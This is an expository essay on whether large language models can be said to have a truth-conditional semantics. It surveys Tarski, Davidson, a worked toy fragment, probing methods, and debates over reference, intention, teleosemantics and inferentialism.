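# Criteria for attributing truth-conditional semantics to a language model

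## What does it mean to say that a language model has a truth-conditional semantics?

Truth-conditional semantics explains the meaning of a declarative sentence by giving its truth condition, which is what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true. A full theory starts with a finite list of words and rules for combining them, and derives a truth condition for every sentence the grammar allows. Logicians and linguists built such theories to describe human and formal languages. Large language models now produce the same sentences that people do, and researchers disagree about whether such a theory is true of these models and what would show that it is.

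A sentence's truth condition is what would have to be the case for it to be true, whereas its truth value is whether it is in fact true or false (or, on some theories, neither). Probably nobody alive knows whether "An even number of passengers left Lyon by train on 3 March 1950" is true, but anyone who reads English knows what would make it true. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that understanding a proposition means "to know what is the case, if it is true", which a person can do without knowing whether it is true. Many factual tests of language models check whether the model gets truth values right. A model that answers "true" to "Paris is the capital of France" may have picked up a fact about Paris, but its answer is weak evidence that it understands how things would have to differ for the sentence to be false.

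Speakers understand sentences they have never met before, so they cannot learn truth conditions one sentence at a time. The usual explanation is that they work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* traces back at least to the logician Gottlob Frege. This explanation relies on compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole.

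### Tarski's definition and Davidson's use of it

The technical pattern came from logic. Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, asked what a definition of "true" for a given language would have to achieve. His test was that the definition must imply, for every sentence of the language, an equivalence of this form:

"Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

In the equivalence "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the inner quotation marks name a sentence, and the words after "if and only if" are about snow. The equivalence looks trivial because the same English words appear on both sides. It looks more informative when the quoted sentence is "Schnee ist weiß", and more so when a finite set of rules has to generate infinitely many such equivalences. Tarski also separated the language under study (the object language) from the richer language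 in which the logician writes the definition (the metalanguage). Without that separation, the definition runs into the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true.

Tarski's definition is recursive. It covers the simplest cases directly, then gives a rule for each way of building larger expressions, so that "F and G" is true just when F is true and G is true. General statements are a problem for rules that mention only truth. Logicians write "everything is white" as "for all x, x is white", and "x is white" by itself is neither true nor false, since x names nothing in particular. So Tarski first defined satisfaction, a relation between objects and such incomplete expressions. Snow, for example, satisfies "x is white". "Everything is white" is then true if every object satisfies "x is white". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's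 *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* attributes this use of satisfaction to the need for compositionality. What satisfies a compound expression can be worked out from what satisfies its immediate parts and how they combine, and no such rule works for truth alone.

Tarski doubted that any of this applied exactly to everyday language, whose structure nobody has fully specified. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, was more hopeful. He proposed that a theory of truth, built with the device Tarski had used to define truth, could serve as an account of meaning. Suppose such a theory derives the right equivalence for each sentence of a language from that sentence's structure. Someone who knew the theory would know what it is for any sentence of the language to be true, and Davidson took this to be, in one good sense, understanding the language.

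A correct statement of a sentence's truth conditions may not give its meaning. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, because both halves are true, but it doesn't explain what "snow is white" means. Davidson replied that a theory has to derive correct truth conditions for every sentence from its structure, and that it is hard to see how a theory that did so could have this consequence. If it treated "snow" as a word for grass and "white" as a word for green, for instance, it would also make "snow melts" true if and only if grass melts. This reply works better against crude mismatches than against subtle ones. John Foster pointed out in 1976 that any theory that yields "S is true if and only if p" will also yield "S is true if and only if p, and it is not the case that both q and not q", because the added clause is a logical truth. Both equivalences are correct,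 but only the first gives the meaning of S. Getting the truth conditions right across a whole language therefore greatly narrows down what its sentences mean, without quite settling it.

A second way to state a sentence's truth condition is as the set of possible situations, or ways things could be, in which the sentence is true. The sentence is true if the actual situation is in this set and false otherwise. Sets also make entailment easy to define. One sentence entails another when every situation that makes the first true also makes the second true, which means that the first sentence's set is contained in the second's.

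### A fragment small enough to compute

Consider a toy piece of English with two names, "Ada" and "Ben", two predicates, "is a pilot" and "is a swimmer", and the words "not", "and", "every" and "believes that". Ada and Ben are the only people there are. Each of them may or may not be a pilot and may or may not be a swimmer, which makes four yes-or-no facts and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations. (Strictly, a situation must also settle what Ada and Ben believe. Sentences without "believes that" are insensitive to those differences, so sixteen is enough for them.) The rules are these:

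- "Ada is a pilot" is true in a situation if Ada is in the set of pilots there, and likewise for the other name and predicate.
- "Not S" is true in a situation if S is not true there.
- "S and T" is true in a situation if S is true there and T is true there.
- "Every pilot is a swimmer" is true in a situation if the set of pilots there lies inside the set of swimmers.
- "Ada believes that S" is true in a situation if S is true in all the situations that Ada's beliefs there leave open, and likewise for Ben.

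We can now check entailment by comparing the situations in which each sentence is true. "Ada is a pilot and every pilot is a swimmer" is true in three of the sixteen situations, because Ada must be both and Ben can be anything except a pilot who does not swim. "Ada is a swimmer" is true in eight situations, including those three. So the first sentence entails the second, but not vice versa.

The sentence "Ada believes that not every pilot is a swimmer" has three operators, and we can build its truth condition from the inside out.

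1. "Every pilot is a swimmer" excludes one combination for each person, that of being a pilot without being a swimmer. Three combinations remain for Ada and three for Ben, so the sentence is true in nine of the sixteen situations.
2. "Not" takes the remainder. "Not every pilot is a swimmer" is true in the other seven, where at least one person is a pilot and does not swim.
3. "Ada believes that" looks at the situations Ada has not ruled out. The whole sentence is true if every one of them contains a pilot who does not swim.

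Changing the order of the operators changes the result. "Ada does not believe that every pilot is a swimmer" applies "not" last, and is true if at least one of the situations Ada has left open contains a pilot who does not swim. If Ada has no opinion about pilots, the second sentence is true and the first is false. A system that responded to the words but not their arrangement would miss this difference.

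The rule for belief also differs in kind from the rules for "not" and "and". Working out "not S" in a situation requires only the truth value of S in that situation. Suppose that Ada and Ben are both pilots and both swimmers, so that "Ben is a pilot" and "every pilot is a swimmer" are both true. Ada has seen Ben in uniform but never near water, so she may well believe the first and not the second. Replacing one true clause with the other would then turn a true belief report into a false one, which could not happen if "believes that" depended only on the clause's truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same argument using Mary, who can believe that Barack Obama was president of the United States without believing that John Key was prime minister of New Zealand. The rule for belief needs the whole set of situations in which the clause is true. This is useful for testing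 a language model, because the truth value of the inner clause does not determine whether the belief report is true.

Even the whole set of situations in which a sentence is true is sometimes not enough to settle what someone believes. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" are true in every possible situation, so they share one set, and the rule implies that anyone who believes the first believes the second. More generally, it implies that Ada believes everything her beliefs entail. Some semanticists respond by adding impossible situations, and others by giving sentences structured meanings that keep track of their parts. Davidson included belief sentences in a list of unsolved problems. People don't believe all the consequences of what they believe, so human speakers would also fail a standard that required this of a language model.

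### What a language model is, and how researchers look inside one

A language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. For example, after "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, appends it and repeats.

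A language model passes text through a stack of layers to make a prediction. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer updates a token's activation with information from other tokens, drawing more on the relevant ones. For example, the activation for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can carry information about the class. Numerical weights determine how each layer computes its result, and training adjusts these weights, example by example, to improve predictions. The way the model handles a word like "every" therefore depends on its trained weights, not on a rule that someone wrote.

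Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text and code, often trillions of words of it. The resulting model continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically by training it further on example conversations and then on human rankings of its replies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring from the first stage that such a system only predicts tokens. Anyone who infers this ignores the second stage and mistakes the objective that shaped the network for a description of what the network has come to do.

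Researchers study the internal workings of language models with two main tools, probes and interventions, and Millière and Buckner explain both with grammatical number. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to match the verb to "keys" and disregard the nearer noun, "cabinet". A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether the subject is plural, off the model's activations, using sentences for which they know the answer. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations, for instance by removing the information about number and leaving the rest alone. If the model then starts to produce verbs that disagree with their subjects, it had been relying on the information they removed.

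### Three claims in one sentence

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) narrows the question of whether language models understand language to one about their semantics at the level of words and sentences. Even at the level of sentences, "the model has a truth-conditional semantics" is ambiguous. It may mean that the sentences the model produces have truth conditions. It may mean that the model's judgments track truth conditions, so that its answers about whether a sentence holds in some situation, or follows from another sentence, are the ones the truth conditions require. Or it may mean that the model's internal states compute truth conditions by combining representations of a sentence's parts into a representation of the whole.

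Simple devices show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. A recorded station announcement has a truth condition, but the loudspeaker playing it judges and computes nothing. A table listing the right answer for every sentence up to some length in each of the sixteen situations would give correct judgments about Ada and Ben without composing the sentences' meanings from their parts. A short computer program could apply the rules of the fragment step by step, and so both judge and compute correctly, while nothing in the program made "pilot" a word for pilots. It would run exactly the same if "pilot" and "plumber" were swapped throughout. A system might also work out the right condition internally but lose it in the readout, the step from what it represents to the answer it gives.

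Whether a model's outputs have truth conditions is mainly a question of metasemantics. Semantics describes what the expressions of a language mean, while metasemantics explains what facts give them those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares an anthropologist who records a community's table manners with one who asks what makes those manners, rather than others, the ones in force there. "The last train leaves at 23:40" has a truth condition as a sentence of English, but it is disputed whether a chatbot that prints it has used that sentence or only produced a string that looks like it. The answer depends on how the model's words connect to the human practice that produced its training text, and on which theory of how words refer to things is correct, so a higher score on a reasoning test would not settle the dispute.

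The evidence for judgments is behavioural, and the fragment shows roughly how much is needed. A sentence without "believes that" could have any of 2^16 = 65,536 sets of situations as its truth condition. One correct verdict about one situation rules out half of them. In the situation where Ada and Ben are both pilots and both swimmers, "every pilot is a swimmer", "Ben is a swimmer" and "Ada is a pilot" are all true, so a model that confused the three would still judge them all correctly. A useful test has to try each sentence in several situations and several sentences in each situation.

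The results still need interpretation, because performance (what a system does on a given occasion) is an imperfect guide to competence (the underlying ability). Millière and Buckner point out that a model can succeed because the test items were in its training data or because a superficial cue happened to match the right answers, and it can fail because of demands unrelated to the ability being tested. Another difficulty, which Davidson noticed in interpreting speakers of an unknown language, also applies to models. Which sentences a speaker accepts as true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and Davidson held that nobody can completely separate the two. If a model rejects "every pilot is a swimmer" in a situation where it is true, the model may have the wrong condition for "every", or the right condition and a mistaken view of who the pilots are. Describing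 the situation explicitly in the prompt reduces this problem, though the model can still misread the description.

Claims about what a model computes need evidence from inside it, which probes and interventions can help provide. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones has found, at best, something about truth values. The computational claim requires that the model build states from the parts of a sentence, and that these states differ between sentences with different truth conditions even when both sentences are true. Millière and Buckner also argue that a state counts as a representation only if it can be wrong, and that a probe together with an intervention cannot establish this. For example, if both flies and bees trigger a certain state in a frog, one could say that the state means "fly" and is sometimes mistaken, or that it means "fly or bee" and never is. Choosing between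 these interpretations requires a theory of what the state is supposed to indicate, usually one that appeals to the evolution or training that selected it. The question of what determines meaning therefore applies to the model's internal states as well as its outputs.

Some researchers have tried to judge the question from how models are trained, before any such tests. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, apply the set-based account of entailment to language models and argue that the models cannot learn the full meaning of "every". They start from the sound observation that, in a world of two people, "every pilot is a swimmer" is equivalent to a statement about Ada joined by "and" to a statement about Ben. A model could therefore pass all sixteen tests without having learned anything that extends to a third person, let alone to infinitely many,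 so tests of "every" should use groups of unfamiliar sizes.

The proof itself is less convincing as evidence of a limit on what a model can judge. Asher and colleagues represent a situation as a string of text that lists which objects are blue. They count a model as having learned "every object is blue" only if the probability it gives to each string that fits the sentence stays above a fixed threshold, however long the string is. But a language model calculates the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a long string is improbable whatever its content. A model could give a tiny probability to a list of a thousand blue objects and still answer correctly when asked whether everything on the list is blue.

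## Must a model's words refer to things in the world?

In the toy fragment about Ada and Ben, every truth condition depends on two links that the rules take for granted: "Ada" names Ada, and "is a pilot" picks out the pilots. If "Ada" named nobody, there would be no question of whether Ada is in the set of pilots. Many philosophers draw a general standard from cases like this one. A sentence has a truth condition only if its names pick out objects and its predicates pick out properties, while words such as "not" and "every" contribute through their rules. ("Is a unicorn" meets the standard, because it picks out a property, even though nothing has that property.)

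It is hard to see how the words of a model trained only on text could refer to things in the world. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up word after word without ever learning what any of them stands for. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Millière and Buckner describe a text-trained model as being in a similar position, since it learns which tokens tend to follow others but seemingly never connects them to anything else.

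### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply acceptably with the sort of praise B used to give. Then A reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what "bear" and "stick" refer to, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

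The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and what speakers use it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone does not determine what that form relates to outside language.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning from its training. But *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, which does not strictly cover a current assistant whose post-training also used people's ratings of its answers. The conclusion is also only about learning, and *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) points out that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful text. So the argument, if it works, counts against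 saying that a model's judgments track truth conditions or that its internal states compute them, but it leaves open whether the sentences the model prints have truth conditions.

The story also suggests that a text-trained system will fail when it has to apply words to a new situation. Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears and sticks, but this is only weak evidence against the premises, because people have written a great deal about bears and the octopus had no access to that writing. A fairer test would use a situation that nobody has written about. Success there would at least show that form carries far more information about the world than the octopus story suggests.

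### Reference through chains of use

The third premise matters less if speakers don't need to work out what their words refer to. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that reference depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, a view called externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it with Luke, a logic student whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though Gödel fits his description. His word refers to Peano because it reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would say nothing about anyone, because no such chain leads to their tracks.

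Putnam made similar points about general terms. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the sentence is false. "Beech" still refers to beeches, partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know trees. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

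Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models by arguing that the training data consists of words people used to refer to things, not bare form. Those words have their histories whether or not the model can detect them. On this criterion, a model's word refers to something if the model belongs to a speech community whose use of the word goes back to that thing. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots look like members because they converse in apparently ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have proved it. They end with an imagined person, Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would say that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world does not by itself prevent reference. It is less helpful for deciding whether something else prevents a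 model's words from referring, because Izzy is human and readers will assume that he has the usual human intentions.

Luke refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about him is mistaken, so a model's mistakes about Peano are not evidence that it fails this criterion. Such evidence would have to show that models are not members of the community, perhaps because they lack something that membership requires. A model can also meet the criterion without being good at judging anything, just as Luke refers to Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel. The causal theory therefore supports the claim that a model's outputs have truth conditions, but it does not establish whether the model's judgments track them.

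### Does reference require an intention?

Kripke's account includes a condition that models may not meet. A person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Without this condition, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark would still be talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of the condition, which says that speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker must implicitly intend to follow the community's use, which a small child can do without any notion of reference. They leave open whether a model can have even this implicit intention.

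Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025) that a model's words can refer even if the model doesn't intend to use them as earlier speakers did, because engineers design it to use words as its training texts do. The purpose of the intention is to keep a speaker's use of a name in line with earlier uses, so any mechanism that preserves this continuity would be enough for reference. A model whose use of "Obama" drifted away from its training texts would not meet this condition.

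In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green replies that Koch overstates how closely models' use of words matches that of their training texts. Koch writes that models apply words "in just the same way", but people in those texts apologise, give warnings and describe things they can see, and Koch does not assume that models can do any of this. This objection seems weak, since Koch needs the match only in what names refer to, and a blind speaker can refer to a red beach ball. Green's objection that the causal theory covers only some words matters more for truth conditions. The theory suits names and words for kinds of thing, but nobody introduced "every" or "not" by pointing at something and naming it. Unless those words have meanings, "not every pilot is a swimmer" has no truth condition.

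Green's alternative starts from what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Someone who knows only that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" is a noun followed by a verb can still utter it, and will have said something true if the dog is barking. Models handle grammar well, so Green concludes that all their words carry their usual meanings, including "every" and "not". Evidence that a model was insensitive to parts of speech would count against this. But a short program that filled grammatical templates with random nouns and verbs would also seem to meet this standard, so meeting it shows nothing about whether a system can judge what it prints.

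Jessica Pepp (2025) goes further than Koch and does not require the intention at all. According to Millière and Buckner, she appeals to cases of involuntary reference and to how young children use words, and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. On this view, only a word's descent from earlier uses matters, and finding that it had no such descent would be evidence against reference. Without the intention, something else must explain why the aardvark's owner is not talking about the emperor. Grindrod's (2024) *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* mentions one candidate, Eliot Michaelson's view that events after an utterance, such as how the conversation continues, can help settle what its words referred to.

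Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning, and that models cannot have those intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, and they naturally take her to mean that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" meant, even though her audience reasonably understood it differently. They extend the point to all words, arguing that any string of marks could mean anything under some convention, and that a speaker's intentions are needed to settle which convention applies, as when "boot" means footwear in Canada and part of a car in Britain.

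The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind need not be conscious. A speaker implicitly intends to communicate something if her thought of it explains what she says. They give several reasons why models lack such states. Tokenizers split text by frequency, not by meaning. The token for "bat" gets the same vector whichever bat the text is about. Training rewards only predicting tokens, and the same kind of network could also process sequences of amino acids.

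Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat" is true of the model's input but not of its later layers, where a token's activation depends on the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Andy Coenen and colleagues (2019) on BERT, a 2018 model with at most 340 million parameters, in which the activations for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. The clusters alone do not show that any of them is about animals. But suppose researchers moved an activation from one cluster to the other, and the model went on to write about cricket instead of caves. An internal state would then explain what the model wrote about bats, which comes close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of an implicit intention. They could still deny that the state is a thought about anything, but the dispute would then have moved from tokens to what gives internal states their content.

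Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that chatbots' outputs are meaningless, so they have to explain why chatbots are so useful. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. On this view, a model's sentences strictly speaking have no truth conditions for its judgments to track. But a researcher can still score the model's answers under the interpretation that readers give them, so behavioural tests would give the same results whether or not the view is right.

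### Copied meanings and new names

A photocopied biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call such meaning derivative, because it comes from whoever wrote the original. They argue that a model's text can have derivative meaning even when the sentences are new. They describe a simple program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with one drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name comes from texts about Plato, and the structure from the sentence about Shakespeare.

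The program does not track the truth conditions of what it produces, any more than a loudspeaker does when it plays a station announcement. It would have printed the sentence about Plato whether or not the sentence was true. A large language model may be very different from this program, but we cannot show that by appealing to the history of the words it uses.

For longer text, Lederman and Mahowald require the model to be causally sensitive to intelligibility, meaning whether someone could understand a string by the conventions of the language. A model that picks each word at random according to its frequency could print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" only by chance, so its sentence would be no more meaningful than shapes the wind makes in sand. A modern model reliably produces intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. A model that wrote intelligibly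 regardless of its training data would fail the test.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, a model trained on English* would have the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But the English* texts are intelligible to the people who wrote them, so the example does not vary intelligibility, as it would need to in order to test for it. An externalist can add that the two models' words would refer to different things despite the identical weights, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth. Such examples are more of a problem for theories on which the relations between words fix their meanings.

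Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem themselves. They asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no chain of earlier uses links it to him. They also expect that a model could draw a new picture out of text characters and name its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before the model drew them.

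Perhaps the reference comes from the intentions of some human. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people and find a problem with each:

- **The people who rated answers in post-training.** Models without that training could probably do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.
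- **The user.** A randomly generated prompt could happen to ask for the same thing, with nobody intending anything by it.
- **The reader.** If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be using an English word.

The remaining options are to revise the theory of how names get their reference, to deny that the new names refer, or to accept that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald explore the last option through interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. If a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then say that Lu teaches, reads French and holds office hours. The easiest way to predict these answers is to assume that the model believes Lu is a professor. If it contradicted itself on nearly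 every question about Lu, and about everything else, this explanation would fail. Interpretationism's criterion therefore depends on the model's behaviour, unlike the causal theory's, and meeting it would be some evidence that the model's judgments track truth conditions.

Pepp makes the more modest suggestion that a model might have a basic capacity to have an object "in mind", without full beliefs or intentions. If neither proposal works, names that a model has invented would fail to refer, but the sentences it builds from existing words could still inherit their truth conditions.

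### Functions instead of intentions

Teleosemantic theories explain what something means by its function. On such a theory, if flies and bees both trigger the same state in a frog, that state means "fly", because evolution selected it for its role in catching flies. Philosophers have applied this idea both to a model's words and to its internal states.

Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's theory of linguistic meaning, on the grounds that such theories are a better guide here than theories of what makes a mental state meaningful. Millikan holds that words and grammatical forms survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. The function of a declarative sentence is to give the hearer a certain belief. It does this by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, and this correspondence gives the sentence its truth condition. A particular use of a word is meaningful if the word's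 function helps to explain why it appeared there. The ants' tracks fail this test, as does the output of a program that chooses each word by looking only at the word before. Grindrod thinks a large model passes, because its training has made it sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word in one place and not another. Interventions on a model could count against this by showing that it picks its words through shallow co-occurrence.

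Grindrod also draws on Gareth Evans, who distinguished two roles in a community's use of a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to the stock of information about it. Consumers only take up and pass on that information, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Language models would be consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to join in the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition and requires only that the model has stored the information that goes with the name. A model that could only repeat "Aristotle" would not meet this requirement. The requirement is stricter than needing only a causal chain, but the stored information may be false. As evidence that models store such information, Grindrod cites promising results in which BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, none larger than about 1.5 billion parameters, sorted names into people,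 places and organisations. Like Millikan's theory, this account supports the claim that a model's outputs have truth conditions without requiring the model to judge correctly whether they are true.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) applies teleosemantics to a model's internal states. As explained by Grindrod and by Millière and Buckner, this means that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. The training text can provide the information, because people's dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. It is less clear that next-token prediction can provide the function, since a prediction is judged only against other text. Post-training may provide it, because rewarding accurate answers favours internal states that help the model get the facts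 right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that prediction might be enough in narrow domains, such as the rules of tic-tac-toe. On their account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world.

Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training should make the difference between meaning and its absence, when GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was already impressive without it. This objection assumes that meaning depends on performance. On a teleosemantic theory, function depends on history, so two equally capable systems can differ in what their states represent. Schüle's claim that post-training mostly controls a model's output, without significantly altering its internal representations, is potentially more damaging. If Schüle is right, Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to say that post-training selected those representations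 by preserving them. Another problem is that raters reward answers they believe, so post-training could select a state for tracking what raters find convincing, which is not always what is true.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish whether a mechanism now contributes to a system's success from whether training kept it because of that contribution. They tested for a present contribution by switching the mechanism off in a small grid-world agent and in a set of pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism was contributing, but could not establish why training had kept it. Neither system is a large language model, but intervening on a fully trained chatbot would not establish why training had kept a mechanism either.

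To close the gap, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with feedback on accuracy and one without, and compare their internal states. If a state that seems to track some fact about the world were equally strong in both copies, the feedback would be a poor explanation of its function. If the state appeared only in the copy that received the feedback, this would support one part of the claim about computation, that the model has internal states about things in the world. Researchers would still have to show that the model combines such states into the truth conditions of whole sentences.

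## Is it enough to master which sentences follow from which?

Inferentialists begin with words like "and", "not" and "every", which causal theories of reference do not explain well. Someone who understands "and" will infer "Ada is a pilot" from "Ada is a pilot and Ben is a swimmer", and will infer the longer sentence from its two halves. There seems to be nothing more to know about "and". Inferentialists extend this idea to the rest of the language, holding that a sentence gets its meaning from its inferential role, which is the pattern of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. A language model could then meet this standard by getting these relations right, even if nothing else connected its words to the world.

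### Roles in a mind and moves in a conversation

In Ned Block's version of this idea, conceptual role semantics, a concept in the mind gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill introduce the theory with Block's example from physics in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people couldn't say what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning. According to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Block also required the network to connect what a creature senses with what it does. They add that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them, so knowing which words are similar is not enough.

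In Robert Brandom's version, to assert something in conversation is to undertake a commitment. Other people keep score of what else the speaker is now committed to and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Many of the inferences that matter to Brandom are material, meaning that they depend on words like "apple" as well as on words like "and". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) gives the example of inferring "A is a fruit" from "A is an apple". Brandom thinks this inference is good as it stands, without the premise that all apples are fruit, which a logician might add. He also distinguishes names from predicates by their inferences. If two names stand for the same planet, we can replace either with the other, but in a simple sentence we can replace "apple" with "fruit" and not "fruit" with "apple".

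Piantadosi and Hill apply the psychological version to language models. They point out that people understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass or one larger than a house. People know that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a model might recover the relations between those concepts from the text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They conclude that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another, because nobody can tell what the model means from its architecture or training data.

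Much of the evidence Piantadosi and Hill cite is about similarity, such as the finding that models place words close together when people judge them to be alike. Their theory needs stronger evidence than this, because "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and are alike in many ways, yet each rules out the other. They set a better standard when discussing logic, where they say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with symbols for true and false in the right way.

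Arai and Tsugawa prefer Brandom's version for models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, because these models learn to infer "fruit" from "apple" from patterns in text, without anyone programming a general premise into them. Arai and Tsugawa also argue that truth-conditional semantics is the wrong theory for a model, because what counts as true for the model depends on its training data. They seem to confuse having a truth condition with being able to check whether it is met. The sentence about the train passengers leaving Lyon has a truth condition, although nobody can check whether it is met. They acknowledge that their argument depends on which theory of truth is correct, and they propose one based on consensus.

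In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau (2026) draws on Brandom to shift attention from reference to commitment and accountability, because a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims. Commitments help with instability, since a speaker who keeps track of them will avoid contradictions. They help less with falsehood, because a model could draw every correct inference from a false belief and end up with a large, consistent set of false beliefs.

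### Holism, brown cows and responsibility

If every inference contributes to a word's meaning, any change of opinion could change the meaning of every word. Two models trained on slightly different text would then mean different things by "cow". Piantadosi and Hill accept that meanings change gradually. When people discovered that water is H2O, their concept of water became richer, but it had not been meaningless before. On this view, two speakers need only similar meanings. But similarity is a poor standard for truth conditions, because "all" and "nearly all" have similar roles and still differ in whether one exception makes a sentence false. The problem is less serious for logical words than for "cow", since reading news about cows gives nobody a reason to infer anything new from "and".

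Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related objection in 1991. Suppose people infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a brown cow". The roles of "brown" and "cow" do not predict that inference, so the role of the whole phrase does not come from the roles of its parts. Fodor and Lepore hold that the meaning of a phrase does come from the meanings of its parts, so meanings cannot be roles. Arai and Tsugawa reply that the objection assumes a sharp line between truths of meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and truths of fact. W. V. Quine argued that no such line exists, and a model's training text does not mark one. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that both language and language models are only partly compositional.

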